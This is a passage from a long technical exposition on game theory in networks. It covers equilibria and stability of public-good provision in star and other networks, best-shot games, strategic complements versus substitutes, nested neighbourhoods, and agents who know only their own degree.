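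The star has only two equilibria, one in which the centre provides for everybody and one in which it provides nothing. If the centre provided an amount x strictly between 0 and 1, each of the four spokes would provide 1 − x. The centre would then have access to x + 4(1 − x), which is more than 1, so it would do better to provide less. Nash equilibrium alone therefore does not predict that the well-connected agent free rides.

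The number of equilibria grows quickly with the size of the network. Boncinelli and Pin (2010), in *Stochastic Stability in the Best Shot Game*, counted the maximal independent sets of a random network with 20 agents, each of whom had four neighbours. There were 132, with between four and eight providers:

| Number of providers | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of equilibria | 1 | 17 | 81 | 32 | 1 |

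Since all the agents have the same degree, degree says nothing about who provides in any of the 132.

These existence results depend on links that carry benefits both ways. Suppose agents A, B and C form a ring in which A benefits only from B's provision, B only from C's, and C only from A's. If A provides 1, C provides nothing, so B must provide 1, and A then has no reason to provide. No specialised equilibrium exists, and in the only equilibrium each agent provides 1/2. *Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) studies such networks using kernels, the counterpart of maximal independent sets when links can run one way.

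### Which equilibrium survives a disturbance

A small slip affects the star's two equilibria very differently. Suppose the centre is the only provider and lets its provision fall to 0.99. Each spoke fills the 0.01 gap, so the centre receives 0.04 from the four of them and cuts its own provision to 0.96. As the spokes and the centre keep taking turns, the centre falls to 0.84, then 0.36, then zero, and the spokes end at 1 each. The centre's shortfall quadruples each time because all four spokes separately make up for it and the centre benefits from all four.

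When the spokes are the providers, the equilibrium recovers from small mistakes. If each of the four spokes falls to 0.9, the centre still receives 3.6, well above its target, and continues to provide nothing. The spokes have nobody else to rely on, so they go back to 1. If the centre instead provides 0.1 by accident, the spokes briefly drop to 0.9, but the centre still receives more than its target, so it stops and the spokes return to 1.

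Bramoullé and Kranton showed in 2007 that an equilibrium is stable if and only if it is specialised and every free rider has at least two providing neighbours. With two providers, a free rider gets 2, so a small disturbance still leaves it more than the 1 it needs. With only one, any shortfall makes the free rider start providing, which gives the provider a reason not to return to its original level. In the star, each spoke free rides on one provider in the first equilibrium, while the centre free rides on four in the second, so only the second is stable.

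Equilibria in which two neighbours are both active are unstable for a related reason. Suppose four agents in a circle each provide a third, and then one opposite pair provides slightly more while the other pair provides slightly less. Each agent in the first pair has two neighbours who have cut back, and makes up for both. The difference doubles and keeps growing until the first pair provides 1 each. A single link between active agents makes the lowest eigenvalue of the active network −1 or lower, and at δ = 1 play returns to the equilibrium only if that eigenvalue is above −1.

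The equilibrium in which the centre provides is also fragile, since it disappears as soon as δ falls below 1, while the one in which the centre is idle lasts down to δ = 0.25.

### When the equilibria form a continuum

The two-provider condition leaves many networks without any stable equilibrium. A pair of agents has none, because a free rider in a pair has only one provider to rely on. A line of four agents has none either. Bervoets and Faure (2018), in *Stability in Games with Continua of Equilibria*, trace the problem to the definition of stability, which requires agents to return to the same equilibrium after a small disturbance. If two agents provide 0.4 and 0.6 and a disturbance moves them to 0.41 and 0.59, they are at another equilibrium and stay there. No single division is stable, but the set of all divisions is, because the pair always ends up providing one unit in total.

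Such continuous sets of equilibria are normal. Bervoets and Faure checked every connected network with four to ten agents and found a continuum of equilibria in at least two thirds of those with four agents and at least 99.5 per cent of those with ten. A definition of stability that applies only to isolated equilibria therefore leaves out many possible outcomes.

Under their replacement, a connected set of equilibria is stable if gradual adjustment brings play back to the set, possibly at a different point. They proved that a set is stable in this sense if it contains at least one specialised equilibrium and if, in every specialised equilibrium it contains, each provider's dependants are all neighbours of one another. A provider's dependants are the free riders who have no other provider.

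Links between dependants matter because they affect how much the dependants add in total when a provider cuts back. Suppose a provider with two dependants does 0.01 less. If the dependants are neighbours, they need to add only 0.01 between them, and the provider receives exactly what it cut. If they are not neighbours, each adds 0.01, so the provider receives 0.02 and cuts again. The centre of the star has four dependants with no links among them, so the equilibrium in which it provides alone is still unstable under the new definition. In the triangle with a fourth agent attached, the best-connected corner again free rides in the stable outcomes. The fourth agent provides 1, and the other two corners provide one unit between them, split in any proportion.

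A set of equilibria can be unstable even if it looks stable at one of its points. In one of Bervoets and Faure's examples, with eight agents, agents 6 and 8 each provide one unit while agents 5 and 7 share one unit between them. When agent 5 provides the whole shared unit, a small disturbance cannot raise total provision. But the split can drift until agent 7 provides it all, and then agents 3 and 4 depend on agent 8 alone. Because agents 3 and 4 are not neighbours, a small drop in agent 8's provision then grows, and play leaves the set permanently.

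Gradual adjustment always increases the potential function from the previous section, which equals half of total provision at an equilibrium. After a small disturbance, play can therefore leave one set of equilibria only for another with more total provision. In the star, total provision rises from 1 to 4. Pandit and Kulkarni proved that no equilibrium has a higher total than the specialised one based on the largest independent set, and Bervoets and Faure showed that the set containing this equilibrium is always stable. If a provider in this equilibrium had two dependants who were not neighbours, replacing the provider with both of them would give a larger independent set, which is impossible. Every network therefore has at least one stable set.

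A network may have several stable sets. Of the roughly 11.7 million connected networks with ten agents, 68 per cent have exactly one, most of the others have two, and a few have as many as six. Stability narrows the prediction to a single outcome in the star, but leaves more than one in about a third of the ten-agent networks.

The way agents adjust also matters. If two agents both provide 0.4 and simultaneously switch to their best replies, they alternate between 0.6 and 0.4 forever. Bervoets and Faure found that their results hold when agents move one at a time or in small steps, but may fail when all agents switch at once. Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 analysis used simultaneous rounds, though the same isolated equilibria are stable under both approaches.

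Agents with few neighbours fit more easily into a large independent set, because including one excludes fewer others. Providers therefore tend to be at the edge of the network, but the best-connected agent does not always free ride. If each spoke of the star gains one additional neighbour of its own, the centre still has the most neighbours, with four to each spoke's two, but the largest independent set consists of the centre and the newcomers. Each spoke then has two providers, the centre and its own newcomer, and the equilibrium is stable.

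In the only other equilibria of this network, the centre provides nothing and each spoke and its newcomer together provide one unit. These equilibria form a single connected set, which is unstable because it contains a point where one spoke is the only provider for both the centre and its own newcomer, who are not neighbours. In the only stable outcome, the centre, which has the most neighbours, provides the full amount and the spokes free ride. The line of five is the same network with two arms instead of four, so its stable equilibrium at δ = 1 is 1, 0, 1, 0, 1.

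### Rare mistakes in the best-shot game

Many local public goods, such as a ladder, can't be provided in part. In the best-shot game, which models such goods, each agent either provides the good or doesn't, one provider in the neighbourhood is enough, and the benefit exceeds the cost. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton point out that the best reply in this game is the gap-filling rule rounded to the nearest of the two available actions. An agent provides if no neighbour does, because the gap is then 1, and otherwise has no gap to fill. The equilibria are again the maximal independent sets, but small disturbances are no longer possible because a provider cannot reduce its contribution from 1 to 0.99.

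*Stochastic stability in best shot network games* (Boncinelli and Pin, 2012) studies what happens when an agent occasionally does the opposite of its best reply and the others then adjust. As these mistakes become rarer, play spends nearly all its time in the equilibria that are hardest to leave. Which equilibria these are depends on the mistakes agents can make. If the only possible mistake is that a provider stops providing, they are the equilibria with the most providers.

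Their 2010 working paper explains this with five commuters. Ann and Eve don't know each other, but both are friends with Bob, Cindy and Dan, who don't know one another either. Anyone who drives gives friends a lift, and nobody drives if a friend is driving. This leaves two equilibria. Either Ann and Eve drive, or Bob, Cindy and Dan do. If Ann's car breaks down in the first equilibrium, Bob, Cindy and Dan can still ride with Eve, so they don't drive and Ann stays at home until her car is repaired. The three take their own cars only if Eve's car fails as well. The second equilibrium ends only if all three cars fail. If each car fails on one day in a hundred, independently of the others, two given cars fail together on one day in 10,000 and three on one day in a million. In the long run, therefore, three cars are on the road when two would be enough.

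The other possible mistake is to provide when there is no need. Suppose Ann forgets the offer of a lift and drives. Bob, Cindy and Dan can now ride with her instead of driving. If they do, Eve loses all three of her lifts and has to drive. If Bob drives by mistake in the other equilibrium, Ann and Eve may stop, and Cindy and Dan then have to drive. One mistake is enough to move from either equilibrium to the other, so both survive. Boncinelli and Pin proved that every equilibrium survives in every network if needless provision is the only possible mistake, or if it is at least as likely as a provider stopping by mistake.

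When both mistakes can occur, their relative frequency determines which equilibria survive. Suppose a provider stops with a small probability ε and a free rider provides with probability ε^m, so a larger m makes needless provision rarer. Among the commuters, both equilibria survive if m is at most 2, and only the one with three drivers survives if m is greater than 2. In any network, only the equilibria with the most providers survive if m is at least the largest number of neighbours any agent has.

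A much weaker condition is enough for the star. If the centre provides alone, the arrangement can end as soon as the centre stops. If the spokes provide, it ends only if all four stop at once or the centre provides needlessly. The second arrangement is harder to leave whenever m exceeds 1, meaning that needless provision is the rarer mistake, and the centre then free rides in the long run. Boncinelli and Pin consider this assumption realistic where providing takes effort and depends on something that can break. It is less obvious for goods that people provide out of habit, and there the theory of mistakes would give no reason to expect one equilibrium over the other.

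### The price of stability in the star

The two equilibria also differ in total payoff. When the centre provides alone, all five agents have access to 1 and the group provides one unit, so the sum of payoffs is 5b(1) − c. When the spokes provide, each of them has access to 1, the centre has access to 4, and the group provides four units, so the sum is 4b(1) + b(4) − 4c.

Subtracting the second sum from the first gives 3c − [b(4) − b(1)]. The spokes' arrangement provides three more units, at an additional cost of 3c, and only the centre benefits from them. The centre's marginal benefit equals c at the target and falls beyond it because b is concave, so b(4) − b(1) is less than 3c. The difference is therefore positive, and the group is better off when the centre provides. The stable equilibrium is the less efficient one for every benefit function of this kind.

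As an example, let b(y) = 2c√y, which has a slope of c at y = 1.

| Payoffs in the star with four spokes | Centre provides | Spokes provide |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | c | 4c |
| Each spoke | 2c | c |
| Sum over all five agents | 9c | 8c |

The centre gains a great deal from the stable equilibrium, while each spoke loses half its payoff. The spokes could not do better by refusing to provide, because each would then have nothing until the centre responded.

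The size of the loss depends on how sharply the benefit levels off. If additional units beyond the target are almost worthless, the group wastes nearly 3c on them. If the benefit is close to a straight line between 1 and 4, each additional unit is worth nearly what it costs, and the two equilibria are almost equally good. Pandit and Kulkarni worked out both limits for networks in general. Near the straight-line limit, the best equilibrium is the specialised one whose providers have the most links in total, because each link passes on a unit worth almost c. Here the centre has four links and the four spokes have four in total, so the two equilibria tie. When additional units are worthless, only the cost matters, and in networks without closed loops the best equilibrium is the one whose providers form the smallest maximal independent set.

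In other networks, stability and efficiency need not conflict. In a circle of six, the stable equilibria have every second agent providing 1, which gives each of the three free riders access to 2. Alternatively, two agents on opposite sides can provide 1 each, or all six can provide a third each. Both alternatives use two units instead of three and give everyone access to exactly 1. With the benefit function above, the stable equilibria give a total net benefit of about 11.5c, compared with 10c for either alternative. Providing a third unit costs c, but three agents then have access to a second unit, which each values at about 0.83c. Bramoullé and Kranton (2007) concluded more generally that specialisation can benefit society when the providers are collectively linked to many agents. In the star, the centre has all those links but provides nothing in the stable equilibrium.

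## When the better connected agent must do more, or less

Under substitutes, small spillovers and small disturbances both favour equilibria of the star in which the centre does less than the spokes. Neither gives a rule for all networks, and in some the best-connected agent can provide the full amount even in a stable equilibrium. But for some pairs of agents, one can tell who does more without either assumption and without solving for the equilibrium. This is possible when, leaving the two agents themselves aside, one has all of the other's neighbours and more. The centre of the star and any spoke are such a pair, since the centre has three other neighbours and the spoke has none.

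### Comparing two best replies

Agent i's neighbourhood is nested in agent j's if every neighbour of i, other than j itself, is also a neighbour of j. The two agents need not be linked. In *Games Played on Networks*, Bramoullé and Kranton compare such pairs when agents differ only in their network position. Under complements, j does at least as much as i. Under substitutes with δ below 1, j does at most as much as i in every equilibrium, stable or not. They credit the result for complements to Belhaj, Bramoullé and Deroïan, whose *Network Games under Strategic Complementarities* (2014) proved it for a broad class of games, including some with curved best replies.

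The proof for substitutes takes a few lines. Let S_i be the total action of i's neighbours, leaving out j, and let S_j be the total action of j's neighbours, leaving out i. Nobody's action is negative, so nesting implies that S_j is at least as large as S_i. If i and j are not linked, the proof ends here, because j responds to the larger total and so does no more than i. If they are linked, each also responds to the other:

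x_i = max(0, 1 − δS_i − δx_j) and x_j = max(0, 1 − δS_j − δx_i).

Suppose that j did more than i. Then x_j would be above zero and equal to 1 − δS_j − δx_i, while x_i would be at least 1 − δS_i − δx_j. Subtracting gives

x_j − x_i ≤ δ(x_j − x_i) − δ(S_j − S_i).

The last term can only reduce the right-hand side, so the gap between j and i would be at most δ times itself, which is impossible for a positive gap when δ is below 1.

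Under complements the same steps work without any condition on δ, provided that an equilibrium exists. When i and j are linked and neither is at a floor or ceiling, a single formula gives the gap in both games:

x_j − x_i = −δ(S_j − S_i) / (1 − δ).

If i is a spoke of the star and j is the centre, S_j − S_i is the total activity of the other three spokes, which is 2.86 at δ = 0.2 and 4.29 at δ = −0.2. The formula puts the centre 0.71 below the spoke in the first case and 0.71 above it in the second, as before. The divisor reflects the link between the two agents. Under substitutes it is below 1 and widens the gap, because the spoke does more when the centre does less. Under complements it is above 1 and narrows the gap, because each agent pulls the other towards its own level.

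Two agents whose neighbourhoods are nested in each other must do the same amount, which is why the four spokes always act alike when δ is below 1. Agents who merely occupy equivalent positions in the network can do different amounts. In the two-sided network of six agents, two agents on opposite sides have no neighbours in common, so the rule allows one side to be active and the other idle.

### Relaxing the premises

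At δ = 1 the inequality in the proof only requires S_j to be no larger than S_i, so j can do more than i, but only if j's additional neighbours do nothing. One example is the equilibrium in which only the centre of the star provides, which disappears as soon as δ falls below 1. If links differ in strength, the ranking of linked agents requires δ times the strength of each link to be below 1. The ranking of unlinked agents holds without this condition, including at δ = 1.

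The rule also requires that all agents would do the same amount on their own. If the centre would do 2 alone and each spoke 1, then at δ = 0.2 the centre does 1.43 and each spoke 0.71, although the spokes' neighbourhoods are still nested in the centre's. Nesting also doesn't determine who does more when agents respond to their neighbours' average action. In a star where everyone would do 1 alone, the centre and the spokes would then all do 1/(1 + δ).

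The comparison can hold even when best replies are not linear. Suppose that all agents have the same curved best reply to the sum of their neighbours' actions, and that it always falls by less than one unit for each unit the neighbours add. If j did more than i, then i would face the larger total, but by at most the difference between their actions. So i's action would be lower than j's by less than that difference, which is a contradiction. The comparison therefore holds more generally than the exact link between actions and Katz–Bonacich centrality, which depends on linearity.

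When two agents' neighbourhoods are not nested, their degrees do not reliably show which does more. The star in which each spoke gains one additional neighbour of its own is again an example, now with δ = 0.6. In one stable equilibrium, the centre and the four newcomers do 1 each and the spokes do nothing. In another, the centre does nothing, while the spokes and newcomers do 0.63 each. A newcomer's neighbourhood is nested in those of both the centre and its own spoke, so it does at least as much as either in both equilibria. The centre and a spoke are not nested, because the spoke's newcomer has no link to the centre. The centre has four neighbours and the spoke two, yet the centre does more in the first equilibrium and the spoke does more in the second.

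An agent with more neighbours can also do less under complements, where the linear game has only one equilibrium. Suppose an agent has two neighbours, each of whom has four other neighbours with no further links. At δ = −0.2 the agent does 2.05, because its two neighbours do 2.63 each. The centre of a separate star with three spokes has one more neighbour but does only 1.82.

### Two groups and two actions

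When agents can only join or stay out, complements can produce many equilibria, and the order by degree can reverse completely. Galeotti and colleagues illustrate this with two separate groups, one of three agents and one of four, in which every agent is linked to all the others in their group. As before, joining costs c and brings α for every neighbour who joins. Let α be 2 and c be 3. If everyone in the group of three joins, each member has two active neighbours and gains 1. If everyone in the group of four joins, each gains 3. But an agent who joins alone loses 3, so either group can also remain inactive, and in one equilibrium the group of three joins while the better connected group of four stays out.

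There are therefore four equilibria: both groups are active, neither is, only the larger is, or only the smaller is. In the last of these, the three agents with two neighbours each are active and the agents with three neighbours are not. With continuous actions and the linear best reply, however, each member of the larger group always does more than each member of the smaller one. At δ = −0.2, the levels are 2.5 and 1.67.

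Galeotti and colleagues concluded from this example and from the two equilibria of the star that position and behaviour have no systematic relation when agents know the whole network. This conclusion is right for degree but too strong for nested neighbourhoods. The two groups in the example share no members, so no agent in one is nested with an agent in the other. For a nested pair, the comparison under complements still holds when agents have only two actions. If i joins and the better connected j stays out, j has at least as many active neighbours as i, so j would gain by joining, unless both are exactly indifferent.

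Restricting agents to two actions causes more problems under substitutes. Suppose each agent in the star must provide either 1 or nothing, and rounds its best reply to the nearer of the two. When the centre provides 1, a spoke's best reply is 1 − δ, which rounds to nothing if δ is above 0.5. The equilibrium in which the centre provides alone therefore exists for every δ above 0.5, whereas with continuous actions it exists only at δ = 1.

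Under complements, more of the ranking holds if we consider only the smallest and largest equilibria. Sadler (2022), in *Ordinal Centrality*, starts from the principle that having more neighbours, and more central ones, makes an agent more central. He derives a strong ranking, which contains the comparisons that hold in every equilibrium of every game of complements, and a weak one, which contains those that hold in the smallest and largest equilibria. In the example of the two groups, nobody joins in the smallest equilibrium. In the largest, everyone joins if c is 3, and only the group of four joins if c is 5. An agent with two neighbours joins while one with three stays out only in an equilibrium between these extremes.

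### Networks in which every pair is nested

The comparison is most useful in networks where it applies to every pair. *Games on Endogenous Networks* (2021) defines a nested split graph as a network in which, whenever one agent has at least as many neighbours as another, the second agent's neighbourhood is nested in the first's. The name refers to the split between a core, whose members are all linked to each other, and a periphery, whose members have no links among themselves. One can build any such network by adding agents one at a time and linking each one to everyone already present or to nobody. Adding four unlinked agents and then one who links to all of them produces the star.

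A slightly more complex example has five agents, A to E. A is linked to all the others, B is also linked to C and D, and there are no other links.

| Agent | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of neighbours | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Complements, δ = −0.2 | 2.55 | 2.30 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.51 |
| Substitutes, δ = 0.2 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Substitutes, δ = 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

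Actions rise with degree under complements and fall with it under substitutes. At δ = 0.6 many agents choose the same action, but the order never reverses, and the equilibrium in the table is unique. Degree and the other usual measures of centrality rank the agents of a nested split graph in the same order, so the earlier uncertainty about what "central" means does not arise here.

This class of networks is restrictive, however. It excludes a line of four agents, because each inner agent has an end neighbour whom the other lacks. Bramoullé and Kranton acknowledge that the usefulness of the comparison depends on how many pairs in a network are nested. The class is still of interest because Belhaj, Bervoets and Deroïan (2016), in *Efficient networks in games with local complementarities*, proved that a planner who designs a network for a game of complements, and must pay for the links, would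 choose a nested split graph.

### Which equilibria can be ranked

The two kinds of game mirror each other when we compare agents within one equilibrium, but not when we compare whole equilibria. One equilibrium is higher than another if nobody does less in it and somebody does more. A game of complements with a ceiling on actions always has a lowest and a highest equilibrium. If everyone starts at the ceiling and revises repeatedly, each cut gives others a reason to cut, so actions only fall, and they settle at the highest equilibrium. Starting from the lowest possible actions leads to the lowest equilibrium in the same way. Some equilibria in between may not be comparable, such as the two in which one separate group is active and the other is not.

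Roy and Sabarwal (2007) proved in *On the (Non-)Lattice Structure of the Equilibrium Set* that under substitutes, no equilibrium is higher than another, meaning that everyone does at least as much and somebody does more. If equilibrium y were higher than equilibrium x, everyone's neighbours would do at least as much in y as in x, so nobody's best reply could be larger in y. But everyone plays their best reply in equilibrium, so nobody would do more in y, which contradicts the assumption that somebody does.

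The star's two equilibria at δ = 1 obey this rule. Neither is higher, because the spokes do more in one and the centre does more in the other. The rule also implies that a game of substitutes has at most one equilibrium in which everybody does the same amount, so agents cannot all be stuck at a low level when a higher level for everyone is also an equilibrium. They can be stuck this way under complements, as in the two groups with c = 3, where nobody joining is an equilibrium although every agent would be better off if everyone joined.

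Roy and Sabarwal also considered changes, such as a lower cost of providing, that make agents want to do more whatever the others do. Under substitutes, such a change cannot lead to a new equilibrium in which somebody does less and nobody does more. Some agents may still do less, because their neighbours respond to the same change.

Whether an equilibrium exists depends on which actions are available. With continuous actions and no ceiling, only games with complements can lack one. When agents have only two actions, however, games with complements always have a pure equilibrium, in which nobody randomises. Games with substitutes have one if any two linked agents influence each other equally strongly, as Bramoullé and Kranton showed using the potential function. Without that symmetry there may be none. For example, the one-way ring of three agents from the previous section has no specialised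 equilibrium, so it has no pure equilibrium if agents can provide only 1 or nothing.

### Turning one kind of game into the other

The difference between complements and substitutes depends partly on how the actions are named. If two linked agents each want to join when the other joins, their game is one of complements. If we swap the names of the first agent's actions, so that "joining" now means staying out, the game becomes one of substitutes, because the first agent has less reason to "join" when the second joins. Swapping the names of the second agent's actions too makes it a game of complements again.

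Neary (2026) proved in *When are complements and substitutes dual?* that renaming actions can turn complements into substitutes, or the reverse, across an entire network exactly when the network is two-sided, meaning that it has no closed loop with an odd number of links. The conversion requires renaming the actions of exactly one of the two agents on every link. In a two-sided network, one can do this by renaming the actions of everyone on one side. In a triangle it is impossible. If one renames A's actions and leaves B's alone, C's actions would have to keep their names because of the link to A and change them because of the link to B. The same problem arises in any other loop with an odd number of links.

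A two-action game of substitutes is guaranteed to have a pure equilibrium only if the network is two-sided. On such a network, one can swap the names of the actions on one side, take an equilibrium of the resulting game of complements and change the names back. On any other network, Neary constructs a game of substitutes in which each agent on an odd loop wants to do the opposite of the agent before it, and everyone outside the loop prefers the low action whatever the others do. This game has no pure equilibrium because neighbours around an odd loop cannot all choose opposite actions.

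The star is two-sided, so the result applies to the best-shot game on it. Renaming the centre's actions, so that not providing counts as high, turns the game into one of complements. A spoke then wants to choose high when the centre does, and the centre wants to choose high when at least one spoke does. In the lowest equilibrium, all five agents choose low, so the centre provides and the spokes do not. In the highest, all five choose high, so the spokes provide and the centre does not. These two equilibria could not be ranked under the original labels.

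However, renaming does not preserve the comparison between the centre and the spokes. In both equilibria of the renamed game, all five agents take the action with the same name, while in the original game the centre and the spokes take opposite actions. Reversing only the centre's scale preserves any statement about how one agent's behaviour differs between equilibria, as long as one remembers whose scale was reversed. It does not preserve a statement that the centre does more than a spoke, because that statement compares the two scales.

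One might still hope to use the rule for nested neighbourhoods on the renamed game. Neary points out that reversing the order of actions works with more than two actions as well, so one can try this on the continuous game with δ = 0.2. Measure the centre's action by how far it falls short of 1, and write c′ = 1 − c. The best replies become

c′ = 0.8s and s = 0.8 + 0.2c′,

where s is again the action of each spoke. These are complements, and the best-connected agent might now seem bound to do more. But without neighbours the centre would choose c′ = 0, while a spoke would choose 0.8. The agents no longer differ only in position, so the rule does not apply, and in equilibrium c′ is 0.76 and s is 0.95. Changing the sign of δ, which is what separates the two rows for δ = ±0.2 in the table above, is a different operation. It keeps what each agent would do alone at 1 and changes only how agents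 respond to one another.

Neary's result is therefore about a game's whole set of equilibria. On a two-sided network, the two kinds of game have the same number of equilibria, and methods for finding all the equilibria of games of complements may work for games of substitutes too. Neary suspects that results on how players learn and adjust also carry over.

### Players who imitate and players who do the opposite

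Some games contain both players with strategic substitutes and players with strategic complements. Monaco and Sabarwal (2012), in *Monotone Comparative Statics in Games with both Strategic Complements and Strategic Substitutes*, give the example of criminals, who offend less when enforcement is stricter, and the police, who enforce more when there is more crime. One player with strategic substitutes is enough to prevent any ranking of equilibria, whatever the others are like, if it has a single best reply that falls whenever anyone else does more. In a higher equilibrium the others would do more, so this player would do less, and the equilibrium would not be higher. In a network, only an agent linked to everyone, such as the centre of the star, can meet this condition.

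Two-action games with such mixtures may have no pure equilibrium. The simplest example is matching pennies, in which one player wants to match the other's choice and the other wants to differ. Cao, Sánchez and Zhang (2026), in *Network games with heterogeneous players*, studied two-action games that agents play against each of their neighbours, with payoffs that can differ from agent to agent. They proved that one can rewrite any such game using only three types of agent: conformists, who want to do what most of their neighbours do; rebels, who want to do the opposite; and stubborn agents, who never change their action.

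The rewriting adds stubborn neighbours. Suppose an agent has four neighbours and joins only if at least three of them do. A conformist with the same neighbours would also join when three do, but would be undecided when two do. Adding a stubborn neighbour who never joins breaks that tie, so the conformist joins only when at least three of the original four do. Other cases may need more stubborn neighbours, but the equilibria and the sequence of best replies remain the same.

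Cao and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium exists if no conformist is linked to a rebel, because the two groups can then settle separately. A pure equilibrium also exists despite such links if, for one of the two actions, at least half of each conformist's neighbours are either other conformists or stubborn agents who take that action. All conformists can then take it and have no reason to change, whatever the rebels do. A similar condition applies to rebels who can divide themselves between the two actions.

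A star with a conformist centre and four rebel spokes has no pure equilibrium. The spokes all do the opposite of the centre, so the centre wants to switch, and then the spokes do too. Exchanging the roles doesn't help, because conformist spokes copy a rebel centre who wants to be different. Renaming an agent's actions doesn't help either, because it swaps matching and differing at both ends of each of that agent's links, so one end still wants to match while the other wants to differ.

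*Equilibria in heterogeneous multi-strategy network games* (Pei, Cao and Zhang, 2026) extended the analysis to any number of actions. If every link joins a conformist to a rebel, a pure equilibrium requires each agent's neighbours to be evenly divided among all the actions. This is impossible in the star because a spoke has only one neighbour. A circle of four agents that alternates between conformists and rebels has an equilibrium with two actions, in which one conformist and one rebel take each action.

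Having more actions to choose from can help rebels. When agents on a line have at least three actions, a rebel can always find one that neither neighbour uses. Pei and colleagues proved that a pure equilibrium then exists if and only if every conformist has at least one neighbour who is a conformist or stubborn. The same condition applies to any network without closed loops if there are more actions than any agent has neighbours.

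Both papers prove that the probability of a pure equilibrium tends to zero as a random network grows, under assumptions that keep typical degrees limited and give each type a positive share. Pei and colleagues' argument relies on a small pattern that can occur anywhere in the network. A conformist and a rebel are linked, and each one's other neighbours, if any, are stubborn agents spread evenly over the actions. The stubborn agents' influences cancel out, so the two are left playing matching pennies. One such pair rules out a pure equilibrium for the entire network, and a large enough random network almost certainly contains such a pair.

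Cao and colleagues therefore also study how play evolves, using differential equations to approximate the share of agents taking each action. Play usually moves towards an equilibrium when there are few links between conformists and rebels, but it can cycle when there are many. The same agent may then keep switching between actions, so its position in the network doesn't determine whether it is active.

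## Players who know only how many neighbours they have

All the results so far assume that agents know the network. In the star, for example, a spoke knows that its only neighbour is the centre. People often know much less when they make a decision. Someone thinking about a flu vaccine knows roughly how many people they will meet over the winter, but not who those people will be or how many others each will meet. A student who hopes to become a diplomat expects to work with many foreigners, but must decide which languages to learn before meeting any of them. Galeotti and colleagues modelled such decisions and found that degree predicts behaviour far more reliably than it does when agents know the whole network.

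### Degree as private information

In the model, each agent knows its own degree and has beliefs about its neighbours' degrees. A strategy specifies what an agent would do at each degree it might have, such as providing if it has one neighbour but not if it has more. In a symmetric equilibrium, everyone follows the same strategy, and its action at each degree is a best reply to neighbours who follow it too. Looking only at symmetric equilibria loses little, because in a very large population where agents differ only in degree, those with the same degree face the same problem. If each problem has a single best solution, they also choose the same action.

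Beliefs about neighbours differ from beliefs about the population, because an agent with four links is four times as likely to be at the other end of a given link as an agent with one. In a large population with the star's degrees, there are four agents with one neighbour for every agent with four, so half of all link ends belong to the well-connected agents. A given neighbour therefore has degree 4 with probability 1/2. If the degrees of linked agents are independent, every agent believes this, whatever its own degree. This population is not a collection of stars, since two agents with one neighbour each may be linked to each other.

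### What one more neighbour changes

The central result, which Galeotti and colleagues proved, is that in every symmetric equilibrium, actions never fall as degree rises if the game has strict complements, and never rise if it has strict substitutes. "Strict" means that any increase in a neighbour's action changes the gain from doing more. The result holds if neighbours' degrees are independent and an additional neighbour who does nothing leaves an agent's payoff unchanged. The second condition is met whenever payoffs depend on the sum of neighbours' actions.

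Because degrees are independent, an agent with k neighbours and one with k + 1 expect the same behaviour from each neighbour. The better connected agent is therefore in the other's position with one neighbour added. If that neighbour were certain to do nothing, the two agents would have the same best reply. If it might do something, strict complementarity gives the better connected agent a larger gain from any increase in its action. An action that is best with k neighbours then beats every lower action with k + 1, so the better connected agent does at least as much. Under substitutes, the extra neighbour reduces the gain from any increase, so by the same argument the better connected agent does no more.

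The linear best reply makes the size of the effect easy to calculate. With the quadratic payoff, agents respond to the expected sum of their neighbours' actions. If m is the expected action of one neighbour and nobody is at the floor, an agent with d neighbours does 1 − δdm. Averaging this over the possible neighbours gives

m = 1 / (1 + δD),

where D is the number of neighbours that a neighbour has on average. With the star's degrees, D is 2.5. At δ = 0.2, agents with one neighbour do 0.87 and agents with four do 0.47. At δ = −0.2, they do 1.4 and 2.6.

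In the actual star, the centre does 0.24 under substitutes and 2.14 under complements, in both cases less than an agent who knows only that it has four neighbours. The centre knows that all its neighbours are spokes, who do a lot under substitutes and comparatively little under complements. The less informed agent must allow for the chance that some of its neighbours are as well connected as it is.

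### Why the centre no longer provides

In the best-shot game, let access to the good be worth 1 and providing it cost c, and let q be the probability that a given neighbour provides. The probability that none of an agent's k neighbours provides is (1 − q)^k, and the agent gains by providing if this exceeds c. Since this probability falls with k, in equilibrium agents with fewer neighbours than some threshold provide, those with more do not, and those exactly at the threshold may randomise. Galeotti and colleagues showed that there is only one such equilibrium.

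With the star's degrees, the equilibrium in which the centre provides corresponds to a strategy in which agents with four neighbours provide and agents with one stay idle. Each neighbour then provides with probability 1/2. An agent with one neighbour has no providing neighbour with probability 1/2, so it stays idle only if c is at least 1/2. An agent with four neighbours has no providing neighbour with probability 1/16, so it provides only if c is at most 1/16. No cost satisfies both conditions, so this strategy is never an equilibrium. The opposite strategy, in which agents with one neighbour provide and agents with four stay idle, is an equilibrium for every c from 1/16 to 1/2.

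Earlier, the star's centre stopped providing because of small disturbances or rare mistakes. Neither is necessary here, but the result depends as much on neighbours' degrees being independent as on agents not knowing the network. If everybody knows that the network is a star, each agent can infer its position from its degree, and there is again an equilibrium in which the centre provides. The model removes that equilibrium because an agent with one neighbour can no longer count on that neighbour being well connected.

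Under complements, limited knowledge removes fewer equilibria. In the earlier example with groups of three and four, joining cost 3 and brought 2 for each neighbour who joined. There were four equilibria, including one in which only the smaller group joined. If agents have the same number of neighbours as before but believe that their links could lead to anyone, a given neighbour has three neighbours with probability 2/3 and two with probability 1/3. The equilibrium in which only agents with two neighbours join then disappears, because each would expect 2/3 of an active neighbour and would lose by joining. The other three survive: nobody joins, everybody joins, or only those with three neighbours join.

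### More links, and less from each neighbour

Galeotti and colleagues work through an example in which people come to have more contacts, using the best-shot game with a cost of 25/64, or about 0.39. At first, each neighbour has degree 1 or 2 with equal probability. Agents with one neighbour provide and agents with two do not, so a given neighbour provides with probability 1/2. An agent with one neighbour therefore has no provider with probability 1/2, which is more than the cost, so it provides. For an agent with two neighbours, that probability is 1/4, which is less than the cost, so it relies on its neighbours.

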